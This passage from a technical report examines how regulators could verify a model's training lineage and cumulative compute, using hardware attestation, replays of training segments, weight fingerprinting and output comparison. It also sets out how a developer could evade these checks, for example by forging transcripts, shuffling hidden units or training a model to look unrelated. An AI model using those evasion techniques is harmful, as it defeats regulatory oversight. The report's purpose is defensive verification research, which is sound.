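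These measures don't apply to chips without the feature, or to a developer that runs other software on chips that have it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that purpose-built security hardware would replace older chips in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin work on it. Equipment added to existing chips could arrive sooner, but a developer could detach it more easily.

The protection on current chips is also incomplete. As of April 2025, Nvidia offered an early version of its trusted execution feature that worked within a single machine but not across several, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, including devices that intercept traffic between a processor and its memory. They checked the logic of their protocol with an automated tool, which found no way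 to forge a report, but this result holds only if the hardware is intact.

Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for a government that regulates companies on its own territory, where a large effort to break the chips would be hard to hide. They don't expect it to stop a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted access to the machines, which a state would have if it were checking its own compliance with a treaty.

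## Experiments in re-running a piece of training to test a claimed link

A signed hash record is only as reliable as the chip that signed it, so a verifier that doubts the chip can test a link by repeating some of the training. If job C started from job B's final checkpoint, loading that checkpoint and repeating C's first steps should produce nearly the same weights that C had after those steps. Researchers have tested such replays since 2021, though only on models far smaller than Beam.

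### How a replay works

A replay covers one segment of training, meaning the steps between two adjacent checkpoints in the transcript. The verifier:

1. loads the earlier checkpoint, with its optimizer state;
2. repeats the declared steps, on the declared data in the declared order;
3. measures how far its own weights are from those in the later checkpoint;
4. accepts the segment if the distance is small enough.

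Call the starting weights S, the weights that the developer saved at the end of the segment E, and the verifier's own result R. The verifier accepts the segment if

|R - E| ≤ δ

where |R - E| is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance set in advance.

To test the link between B and C, the verifier uses B's final checkpoint as S and the first checkpoint that C saved as E. A few steps of training move the weights only slightly, so if C really started from some other model, R will stay close to B's checkpoint, E will stay close to the other model, and R and E will be far apart. The test should also catch a smaller lie, such as a claim that B started from a checkpoint A saved three-quarters of the way through when it really started from another of A's checkpoints. R and E would then be about as far apart as those two checkpoints,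 which are separated by many segments of training.

Because a replay tolerates small differences, it can confirm links that a hash can't. Jia and colleagues rounded their saved checkpoints from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to halve the storage, and report that this added very little error. So if a developer rounded B's checkpoint or added a little noise to it before starting C, a replay from the original should still end close to C's first checkpoint. With a lot of noise, the replay would fail and the developer would have to explain the starting weights. Merging or enlarging a model involves no training steps, so the verifier would have to repeat the averaging or copying before replaying the training that followed.

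### Why the same steps give different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2. Adding them in two different orders produces slightly different 32-bit sums, which round to different 16-bit numbers.

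A training chip splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split it differently. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order in which the numbers are added. The resulting differences are tiny, but they accumulate because every training step builds on the last.

Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They trained it for 78,000 steps, then repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The repeat ended 96 per cent as far from the original as a model trained independently from a different random start. When they instead repeated one step at a time, starting each time from the saved weights, the largest gap was about 0.1 per cent of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check short segments, because it can't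 expect to recognise the result of retraining a whole model, even if it has the compute to do so.

Training software has a setting that forces chips to add numbers in a fixed order. The setting cut the full-run gap for ResNet-20 to 57 per cent but did not help with the larger ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The effect isn't always so large. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different types of chip ended up an average distance of 1.1 apart, compared with 133.2 for models that saw the same data in different orders.

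The same random seed can produce different numbers on different chips. Srivastava and colleagues tested PyTorch, the widely used training software, on five types of chip and got identical sequences only when the program requested no more than 40,960 numbers at a time. Their starting weights matched anyway, but a rule requiring developers to generate starting weights from a seed should specify a generator that produces the same numbers on every chip.

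### The original test and its tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error from any honest re-run and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. In the proof-of-learning experiments, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data (every 390 steps) kept these two values far enough apart to set a tolerance between them. Many developers already save checkpoints this often, so the proof needed no extra storage.

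The verifier also has to choose which segments to replay. Jia and colleagues proposed replaying the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, reasoning that a forgery would have to contain an unusually large one. To test this, they joined two genuine but unrelated runs into one false history. The jump at the join was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, and far larger than any genuine training step. Replaying the largest step from each of the 200 passes would have caught the forgery, while replaying 200 randomly chosen steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of catching it.

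They also tried to work backwards from a finished model to a plausible random start. Each backward step took at least as much computation as a normal training step, and after 50 steps the weights still failed a statistical test of randomness. In real training, the same test rejected ResNet-20's weights after an average of seven steps and ResNet-50's after one. B's final checkpoint would therefore fail the test if a developer presented it as random weights.

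Other researchers have since produced false transcripts that passed early versions of the replay test and took less work than honest training. Some later designs make the replay exact, which leaves a forger no tolerance to exploit. Others choose segments at random once the developer can no longer alter the transcript. Choi and colleagues added a test of whether each checkpoint has briefly memorised the data it was just trained on. Srivastava and colleagues point out that models may not always do this, and that the test covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer.

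### Making the replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues have the developer calculate with 64-bit numbers, which hold more digits than the training needs, and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Hardware differences normally affect only the last digits, so the rounding erases them. But when a value is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round it up and another down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and whoever repeats the training copies those choices.

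With the log, the repeated training matched the original exactly for every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip. The team tested full training of ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Rounding without the log failed to produce a match, even though the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
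| Ordinary training time | 24 s | 8 s |
| Developer's time with the log | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Size of the log for each step | 91 to 105 MB | 18 to 22 MB |

Hashes become useful again when training can be reproduced exactly. The developer can store a tree of checkpoint hashes. An auditor that repeats the training can then compare its own tree with the developer's and follow the mismatched branches to the first wrong checkpoint.

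Arun and colleagues get exact results with RepOps, a software library that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. This needs no log but leaves part of the chip idle, which slows training. The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the chip. Training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. Training DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, took 312 per cent longer on the A100. In the largest test, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the team fine-tuned only an adapter, which took 126 per cent longer.

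One objection to the rounding method is that nothing guarantees that hardware errors stay in the extra digits. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but Srivastava and colleagues did eliminate the differences between runs in both of their tasks.

Verde, the dispute procedure built on RepOps, is for cases where two parties have run the same training and got different results. A referee with little computing power finds out which one is wrong:

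1. Each party sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints at regular intervals.
2. The referee finds the first interval whose starting hashes match and whose ending hashes differ.
3. Both parties repeat that interval, saving checkpoints more often, until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step.
4. They compare hashes of every operation within that step, and the referee carries out the first one on which they disagree.

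With 20 checkpoints in each round, the parties repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1 per cent, but storage for the 8-billion-weight model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The procedure guarantees a correct result only if at least one of the parties is honest.

Verde was meant for customers who pay two companies to do the same job. Doing that for job C would double its cost, but a verifier could use Verde and repeat only the disputed segment. If the replay failed and the developer blamed the verifier's chips, the two sides could search for the first operation where their results differed and recompute that operation on a small machine they both trust.

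A cryptographic proof would let a verifier check training without repeating any of it, but such proofs are still far too slow. According to Srivastava and colleagues, one took 22 minutes for a single step on an image model with 10 million weights, while their own method took about 6 seconds.

### Random segments from a committed transcript

*SciCheck* gives the developer no chance to prepare for the replay. It splits training into segments of 50 steps. After each pass through the data, the developer hashes that pass's checkpoints into a tree and posts the root on a public ledger. A random number that becomes available only after this posting, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier will replay. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest.

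The test also measures error differently. It divides the distance between the verifier's result R and the declared result E by the distance the weights moved from the starting checkpoint S during the replay, or |R - E| / |R - S|. An honest segment scores close to 0, while a segment that the developer never trained, submitting the same checkpoint as both start and end, scores exactly 1. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a model of its own, replays parts of that run and multiplies the largest error by ten.

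The experiments used three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In some runs the simulated cheater stopped training early and invented the rest. The verifier replayed ten segments from each run.

| Share of the run invented | Predicted chance of passing | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | at most 35 per cent | 31 to 49 per cent |
| 30 per cent | at most 3 per cent | 2 to 4 per cent |
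| 50 per cent | at most 0.1 per cent | 0 |

Replays caught every run in which the cheater had tampered with the training data or weight updates throughout. They wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of honest runs for one network, an image classifier whose calculations vary from run to run on the same chip, and none for the other two. For that classifier, the tolerance reached 0.84 in some tests, and a segment in which the cheater had invented only the last 15 of the 50 steps passed with an error of 0.58. A tolerance this loose would matter less for checking lineage, because the weights of an unrelated parent should give an error far above 1.

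Replaying ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trained its own model first. That would not be feasible for job C. A verifier could instead replay one segment several times on different chips and set the tolerance based on how much the results differ.

The developer needed 5 to 17 times less storage than it would have needed to keep every checkpoint. The team simulated the random draws without building the ledger, and did not test transcripts that a forger had designed to pass a replay.

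The protocol has an important gap for linking jobs because it does not check that the segments form one continuous run. A developer could therefore submit real segments from one model and the final weights of another. The team suggests comparing the hash of each segment's final weights with the hash of the next segment's starting weights, as a verifier would do with the declared hashes of jobs B and C.

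### How many segments to replay

If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier replays k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 - (1 - s)^k

If 1 per cent of a run's segments are false, replaying 300 segments chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance (1 - 0.99^300) of including at least one false segment. If 10 per cent are false, 29 replays give the same chance. The number of replays needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so random checks are efficient against a developer that cheats in many places, for example by training on undeclared data throughout.

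A false claim about a job's parent may be detectable in only one segment of training. Suppose job C has 1,000 segments and its developer falsely claims that it started from random weights. Every segment after the first is genuine and would pass a replay. A verifier that replays 30 segments at random has a 3 per cent chance of picking the first one, and would have to replay 950 to reach 95 per cent. *SciCheck* has the same weakness. In its experiments, the chance of catching a single altered segment was between 1.5 and 12 per cent.

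However, the verifier knows where each declared job begins, so it should always replay the first segment of every job. One such replay then does what 950 replays of randomly chosen segments would do. The four-job example needs four replays, one from A's random start and one at each of the three joins.

A developer could respond by moving the false join to the middle of a job, as in the glued histories that Baker and colleagues describe. Random replays would probably miss it there too, so the verifier would also need to run their check for sudden jumps in the weights and replay the segments with the largest jumps. The jumps were easy to spot in the joined runs that Jia and colleagues tested, but a forger who knew about the check would try to make the jump smaller. Random replays are still worth doing because they make it risky for the forger to spread the change over many segments.

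### From small models to job C

The largest models in these experiments are tiny by the standards of frontier training.

| Work | Largest model | Weights | How many times larger Beam is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciCheck* | Small test networks | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 23 million | 22,000 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2 | 117 million | 4,300 |
| Arun and colleagues, full training | Llama | 1 billion | 500 |
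| Arun and colleagues, adapter only | Llama | 8 billion | 63 |

The number of chips may be a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. RepOps gives identical results only when the whole model runs on one chip, and Srivastava and colleagues have not adapted their method to training across several. Job C used 6,144 chips, which constantly add their results together over a network. A verifier with a smaller cluster would divide the model differently and so add the results in a different order. Liu and Sharma tested their system, which reruns 1 per cent of training steps, on at most two chips.

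Another difficulty is that RepOps supports only 32-bit calculations, while developers often train in 16 bits to save memory and time. RepOps has this limit because chips follow a common standard less consistently for 16-bit calculations.

The rounding method's log would also be very large, because it grows with the amount of data. For GPT-2, the log came to about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, Beam's pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens would produce a log of more than 800 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token.

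An approximate replay doesn't need a log, so the original test might work on job C. If C saved 1,000 checkpoints in 26 days, each segment would be 37 minutes of work for the full cluster. On a trusted cluster of 512 chips, assuming the speed falls in proportion, a segment would take about seven and a half hours. Replaying the join and 30 random segments would take ten days, and using 300 random segments instead would take about three months. Keeping all 1,000 checkpoints at 6 terabytes each would take 6 petabytes, but if the developer kept only the 31 segments to be replayed, as in *SciCheck*, they would take about 250 terabytes.

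Re-running only the join could take much less compute. A rule could require every job to save an extra checkpoint after its first ten steps. If each step took 20 seconds on the original cluster, the verifier could replay those steps on its 512 chips in about 40 minutes, and the developer would have to store only the checkpoints from before and after them. The developer could also use slower, exact calculations for those ten steps without noticeably delaying the job.

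## Experiments that compare the weights of two models

If the hash of job C's starting file matches nothing on record and no transcript survives, a verifier can still compare the models' weights. If C started from B's final checkpoint, C's final weights should resemble B's far more closely than chance would allow. Researchers have built about a dozen tools to measure this resemblance, mainly to catch companies that release an altered copy of someone else's open model as their own.

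### Why independent models have unrelated weights

Each layer of a language model computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, which have no natural order. The twelfth unit of a layer might respond to dates in one model, while in another the three-thousandth unit, or several units together, might do so. The random starting weights largely determine which units come to respond to what during training. Two models with different random starts therefore end up with unrelated weights, even if they are trained on the same text.

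In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points, up to 18 billion tokens. Their main weight test found no relationship, with p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, where a p-value is the probability that two unrelated models would look at least that similar. The run was only about 1 per cent as long as the training of Meta's Llama 2, but the same method also found no relationship between fully trained independent models.

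A derived model begins as an exact copy of its parent, and each training step changes the weights only slightly. The usual measure of how close they remain is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two models' weights position by position and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two weight vectors, so the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the score. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones should score near 0. The table applies the formula to four invented weights.

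| Model | Weights | Similarity to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2, -1, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Derived model | 2.1, -0.9, 2.8, 1.2 | 0.997 |
| Independent model | 1, 3, -1, 2 | -0.13 |
| Derived model, each weight moved one place | 1.2, 2.1, -0.9, 2.8 | 0.03 |

With only four weights, an independent model can score -0.13 by chance. With a million independent random values, chance scores would typically be around 0.001. Real models score a little higher because they share some structure. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a score of 0.089 between Llama 2 and an independently trained model of the same design, and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

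### Rearrangements that leave the model's behaviour unchanged

The last row of the table shows how a developer could hide a parent model. Reordering the hidden units, along with the connections into and out of them, changes the value at nearly every position in the file but doesn't change the model's answers.

Suppose a layer has two hidden units. The first multiplies its input by 3 and its output by 4, and the second multiplies by 5 and then by 1. Ignoring the non-linear step in between, their combined effect is 3 x 4 + 5 x 1 = 17. Swapping the units gives 5 x 1 + 3 x 4, which is also 17. Doubling the first unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight gives 6 x 2 + 5 x 1, which is again 17. This rescaling does not affect behaviour in some networks, but in others, including GPT-2, it changes the answers because of the non-linear step.

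Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. This reduced the plain cosine similarity between each model's weights and its parent's by more than 93 per cent. The shuffle takes almost no computation, so a verifier can't rely on plain cosine similarity if a developer wants to hide the link between two models.

One remedy is to compare quantities that the rearrangements can't change, such as the 17 in the example. For a whole layer, this means multiplying the matrix of outgoing weights by the matrix of incoming ones. HuRef, a method from 2024, uses such quantities. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how HuRef builds them from several parts of the model. But Zhu and colleagues found other rearrangements that HuRef misses.

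Other tools use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions and don't change when its rows or columns are reordered. *SELF* (2025) combines them with a related set of numbers, and *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses them to match the layers of models with different depths. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) needs only the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer, and compares how it rises and falls from the first layer to the last. A model with 32 layers yields only 32 such numbers for each type of matrix, so two unrelated models are more likely to match by accident than in a comparison of millions of weights.

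The alternative is to undo the rearrangement before comparing the weights. *AWM* (2025) finds the reordering that best lines up the two models' input layers, then compares their attention weights with a measure that rotations don't affect. According to a published summary, *AWM* separated related from unrelated models perfectly on 150 pairs and took less than 30 seconds.

### A test with a known rate of false alarms

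A similarity score doesn't tell a verifier how often an innocent developer would get the same result. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that does:

1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each hidden unit in one with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once.
2. Check whether the pairs follow the original order. In related models, unit 1 should pair with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2. In unrelated models, the order should be random.
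3. Convert the strength of the match into a p-value.
4. Repeat for every layer and combine the results.

The p-values are reliable because ordinary training treats a hidden unit the same way wherever it sits in the layer, so the order of the units in one model carries no information about the order in an unrelated one. This holds whatever data the models were trained on, so a developer that used the same public text as a competitor is no more likely to be falsely accused.

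The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave each of those an extremely small p-value.

This version fails if someone shuffles the hidden units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which feeds the same text to both models and pairs their hidden units twice, using two sets of values whose orders must match for the model to work. If the models are related, the two pairings agree even after a shuffle. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while every related pair had a p-value below 10^-300. Nobody has proved that the second version's false-alarm rate holds in general.

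The team also tried to defeat the second version by replacing layers. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replaced one of its 32 feed-forward layers at a time with a new layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. The test still recognised the replaced layers. A developer with a large budget could replace many layers at once, which would be a harder challenge for the test.

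### Scores for pairs of models

Thakur and Khoury start from the same products of incoming and outgoing weights, but remove a pattern that training produces in all models of this kind. Each layer adds a correction to the values that pass through it, and in trained models each layer's product acts partly as a uniform scaling of its input. Because even unrelated models share this part, Thakur and Khoury subtract it, compute the cosine similarity between what remains of the two models' products, and average over the layers. In their experiments on small GPT-2 models, the subtraction reduced the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

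Tests of the score covered 45 pairs of GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, and two sets of much smaller networks with 52 and 159 pairs. Every derived model in the GPT-2 set and the 52-pair set scored above every unrelated one. Another test compared Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape. Meta's chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, a version that Meta trained further on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004.

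Distilled students scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. The European Commission also leaves the teacher's training compute out of a student's total, so the score matches the counting rule for distillation.

The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is large, but the formal guarantee is weak. Thakur and Khoury set the cutoff at the highest score among known independent models, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in n + 1 for n such models. With seven models, the chance is at most 1 in 8. Other perfect results come from similarly small samples. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports no errors on 29 pairs for either its own method or an adapted HuRef, and lists accidental matches in large registers of models as an open problem.

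*REEF* (2024) instead compares activations, the hidden values that two models compute when they read the same 200 questions. This works for models of different shapes, but it was less reliable in recent tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) ran it on 14 models from seven families, and some unrelated pairs scored as high as related ones. Models can come to represent the same questions in similar ways without sharing any weights. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced REEF on 34 models, where it ranked the true parent first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. A verifier could use REEF to shortlist possible parents, but would need to compare the weights to confirm one.

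### What later changes do to the resemblance

Developers routinely quantize a model after training or prune it by removing weights that matter little. The table gives results from the detection papers' own tests. Dashes mark combinations without a result to compare.

| Method | Light fine-tuning | Continued training | Pruning | Quantization | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (p-value) | Extremely small for all related pairs | Below 10^-300 after 37.5 per cent more training | Found the layers of Llama 3.1 that Meta cut down to make Llama 3.2 | – | – |
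| Thakur and Khoury (score) | 0.995 and 0.996 | 0.980 after 33 per cent more training on the same data; 0.336 for CodeLlama | At least 0.855 with up to 70 per cent of weights removed | 0.999 | Perfect separation, on small networks |
| *AWM* (separation of pairs) | Perfect | Perfect, up to 5.5 trillion tokens | Perfect | – | – |
| *SELF* (distance) | – | – | Still detected at a pruning ratio of 0.25, which badly damaged the model | – | – |

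Small random changes barely lower the cosine similarity because they are unrelated to the weights and largely cancel out in the sum. If a developer adds noise a tenth as large as the weights themselves, the cosine similarity to the original is 1 / √(1 + 0.01), or about 0.995. Noise as large as the weights would still leave it at 0.71, but would almost certainly ruin the model. Adding a little noise to B's checkpoint before starting job C therefore breaks the hash match but leaves the weights very similar.

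A developer can hide the link between two models better by training one specifically to look unrelated to the other. Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network. Lowering the score to the detection cutoff reduced performance by 1.5 per cent, and pushing it reliably below the cutoff reduced performance by 12 per cent. Nobody knows how these losses would change for a large language model, and a developer facing a legal threshold might well accept a loss of 1.5 per cent.

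### Training as much again as the parent

Most tests of these methods use light fine-tuning, but compute structuring involves far more training at each step. In the four-job example, job B adds 100 per cent to the compute already spent on its starting checkpoint, job C adds 50 per cent and job D adds 33 per cent. The link between B and C is the one a developer would gain from denying.

Llemma, a mathematics model, has the largest known proportional increase in training in these tests. Its lineage adds 750 billion tokens to Llama 2's training, an increase of 37.5 per cent. Zhu and colleagues' test still identified the two models as related with near certainty. Job D's increase would fall within this tested range, but those of jobs B and C are larger.

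*AWM* still worked after as many as 5.5 trillion tokens of extra training. That is more than twice the number used to pretrain Llama 2, but less than a quarter of the 23.8 trillion used to pretrain Beam. The test depends on how large the extra training is relative to the parent's own. None of these results shows that a fingerprint survives continued training that used as much compute as training the parent did.

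CodeLlama's score allows a rough estimate for models with more extra training. Llemma was itself a continuation of CodeLlama, so CodeLlama's score fell to 0.336 after less than 37.5 per cent extra training. If the score keeps shrinking by the same factor for each equal amount of training, and CodeLlama's extra share was between 25 and 37.5 per cent, a model with 50 per cent extra training would score between about 0.1 and 0.25, and one with 100 per cent extra between about 0.01 and 0.05. Even 0.01 would be 25 times the highest score of any independent model in that comparison.

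This extrapolation is rough because the score depends on more than the amount of training. The small GPT-2 models kept a score of 0.980 after 33 per cent more training on the same data, whereas CodeLlama's further training used a new kind of text. The size of each update probably matters too. Fine-tuning usually makes small updates, but a developer that splits one pretraining run into four jobs would keep making large ones through most of the sequence, so early checkpoints might change far more than CodeLlama did.

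Researchers could settle much of this without training anything, by comparing one of AI2's published OLMo 2 checkpoints from a quarter or half of the way through a run with that run's final checkpoint. A rule could also require an extra checkpoint after each job's first few steps, which would make the problem easier because it would be almost identical to B's final checkpoint.

### Working out which model came first

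Knowing for certain that two models are related is not enough to determine their total compute. Suppose a verifier finds that the models from jobs B and C are related. If C continued from B, its cumulative compute is 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP. If both continued separately from A, each model has 8 x 10^24 FLOP and neither passes the EU threshold. Cosine similarity is high in both cases and is the same whether B is compared with C or C with B. Neither Zhu and colleagues' method nor Thakur and Khoury's can distinguish a parent from a sibling.

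Early methods for finding which of two related models was the parent measured each model separately. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses the distance between weights to decide which models are neighbours, and the frequency of extreme weight values to decide which neighbour is the parent.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family, the witness, to identify which of two models is the parent of the other. From each candidate, the method computes the cosine between the directions to the other candidate and to the witness, then picks the candidate with the lower cosine as the parent. For example, suppose the parent is at (0, 0) on a map, and the other candidate and the witness, both derived from it, are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the two directions are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. From the other candidate,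 they are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71.

In general, if ρ is the cosine between the two models' changes from the parent, and λ is the size of the candidate child's change divided by the size of the witness's, the rule gives the right answer when

ρ < λ / 2

So the method can fail when two derived models changed in similar ways, or when the child changed far less than the witness.

The team tested 176 language models in 16 families, each with one base model and its fine-tuned descendants. With one witness, the method identified the right parent in 95.3 per cent of 1,542 decisions. On the same models, the extreme-values method reached 74.4 per cent, and another method, based on the overall size of the weights, reached 76.9 per cent. The team took the correct answers from developers' declarations on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so false declarations would distort the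 figures.

Adding noise to the child did not reduce the method's accuracy, and removing up to half of the child's weights had little effect. When the team rounded the child's weights to 8 bits, the method was right in 794 of 800 cases. It also usually placed a merged model after the base that its parents shared, but it can't identify those parents.

Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, which determines the total for B and C, was harder. Li and colleagues achieved 82.4 per cent accuracy with the two kinds of pair weighted equally, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

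In a chain of jobs, each checkpoint descends from the one before, which creates a problem that families of fine-tuned models rarely have. For example, one job might move the weights from A at (0, 0) to B at (1, 0), and the next might move them the same distance in a new direction, to C at (1, 1). The directions from B to A and C are at right angles, while those from A to B and C are only 45 degrees apart. With C as the witness, the rule would wrongly name B as the parent of A. The three positions would be the same if B were a base model and A and C had both come from it, so positions alone can't distinguish the two histories.

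The team put five chains of three fine-tuned models in the correct order, but it already knew which model was the base. For a chain of pretraining jobs, the verifier would need another way to know which model came first, such as confirmation that A started from random weights. Dated hashes could also help, because if B's hash was on file before job C began, B can't have come from C.

### Who could run the comparison

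All these methods need both models' weights, so outsiders can't apply them to a model that a company offers only through an online service. A regulator would have to obtain the weights, which companies guard closely. One solution is the kind of trusted, isolated cluster that Shavit proposes for checking transcripts. Each developer would load its checkpoint onto the cluster, which would release only the comparison score.

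Computing power would not be an obstacle. Li and colleagues processed all 176 models in about eight hours on one GPU. Frontier models are much larger, but the work is mainly reading and multiplying matrices and involves no training.

The third party may not need complete files. The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, whereas a full download of a model with 7 billion weights is 15 gigabytes. It compares the sample with a database of known models and can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. Because it always samples the same positions, a developer could try altering only those weights. A verifier with the whole file could instead choose positions in secret.

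HuRef can check a fingerprint without the developer sharing the weights. According to the survey, it uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a model's owner show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. With either approach, the verifier still has to make sure that the developer supplied the right model, for example by checking that the file matches a hash that attested hardware recorded when the job ended.

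A comparison also needs a candidate parent, so if the developer never handed over the checkpoint from job B, the verifier has nothing to compare with C. The verifier might still find a sign of the missing job in the developer's other models, because two models that came from the same hidden checkpoint will resemble each other. If two models resemble each other in this way but the developer declared that each started from its own random weights, at least one of those declarations must be false.

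## Experiments that compare only the outputs of two models

In an output test, a verifier looks for signs that two models share an origin by comparing only their answers. If job C started from B's final checkpoint, C's model should still resemble B's in small ways, such as which word it picks when several would do. Even if a company keeps a model's weights secret and offers it only through an online service, a verifier could run some of these tests as an ordinary customer, without the developer's cooperation.

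Most services return only text. Some also return token probabilities, the chance the model assigns to each possible next token. From text alone, a verifier can find the most likely next token by turning off random sampling. If the service doesn't allow that, the verifier can repeat the question and take the most frequent answer.

Three published tests use model outputs in different ways. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) counts how often two models continue a sentence with the same token. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the order of the parent's training data. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) checks whether the suspect model repeats the parent's mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

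| Test | What the verifier needs from the suspected parent | What it needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Its next token on each prompt | Its next token on each prompt |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The order of its training data | Token probabilities, or a large number of text answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its scores for each answer option | Text answers |

### Counting matching next tokens

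The procedure in *Model Provenance Testing* has four steps:

1. The verifier collects unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". It avoids sentences with an obvious next word, because every model would get those right.
2. It sends each sentence to the suspect, to the candidate parent and to a set of control models. A control is a model with similar abilities that can't be an ancestor of the suspect.
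3. It records the first token of each answer, then calculates how often the suspect agrees with the candidate and with each control.
4. It tests whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

Each control has its own null hypothesis, which is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with that control. The verifier reports a link only if it can reject all of these hypotheses. For each one it calculates

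z = (a - b) / √(2m(1 - m) / T)

where a is the rate of agreement with the candidate, b is the rate with the control, m is the average of the two and T is the number of prompts. A larger z means that chance is a less likely explanation.

Suppose the verifier tests whether C came from B with 1,000 prompts and ten controls. C's model agrees with B's on 450 prompts, with the closest control on 400 and with each of the other nine on at most 350. For the closest control, m is 0.425 and z is 0.05 / 0.0221, or about 2.26. If the null hypothesis were true, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.2 per cent of the time.

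Making ten comparisons increases the probability that at least one p-value is small by chance, so the verifier sorts the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. The smallest must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Here the largest is 0.012 and the other nine are below 0.00001, so the verifier reports a link. With the same percentages but only 300 prompts, the closest control's p-value would be 0.11 and the verifier would not report a link.

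Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of public models. Collection A has ten base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tuned versions of each. Collection B has 57 smaller base models and 383 models derived from them. In the main experiments, the verifier did not start with a particular candidate parent, so it picked the model most similar to the suspect and tested it against all the others. Precision is the share of reported links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the verifier reports.

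| Prompts | Precision, A | Recall, A | Precision, B | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

A verifier that uses more prompts finds more of the real links but also reports more false ones. With 1,000 prompts, it can't distinguish agreement of 42.5 per cent from 40 per cent (p = 0.13), but with 3,000 prompts the same gap is significant. Some unrelated models are slightly more alike than others, and with enough prompts the verifier will detect that too. The 5 per cent limit on false alarms therefore covers only errors from the random choice of prompts.

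A verifier checking jobs B and C would already have a candidate parent. When the team gave the verifier a candidate that was the true parent half the time, recall stayed the same and precision rose to about 100 per cent. But most of the wrong candidates were random base models, so they were fairly easy to rule out.

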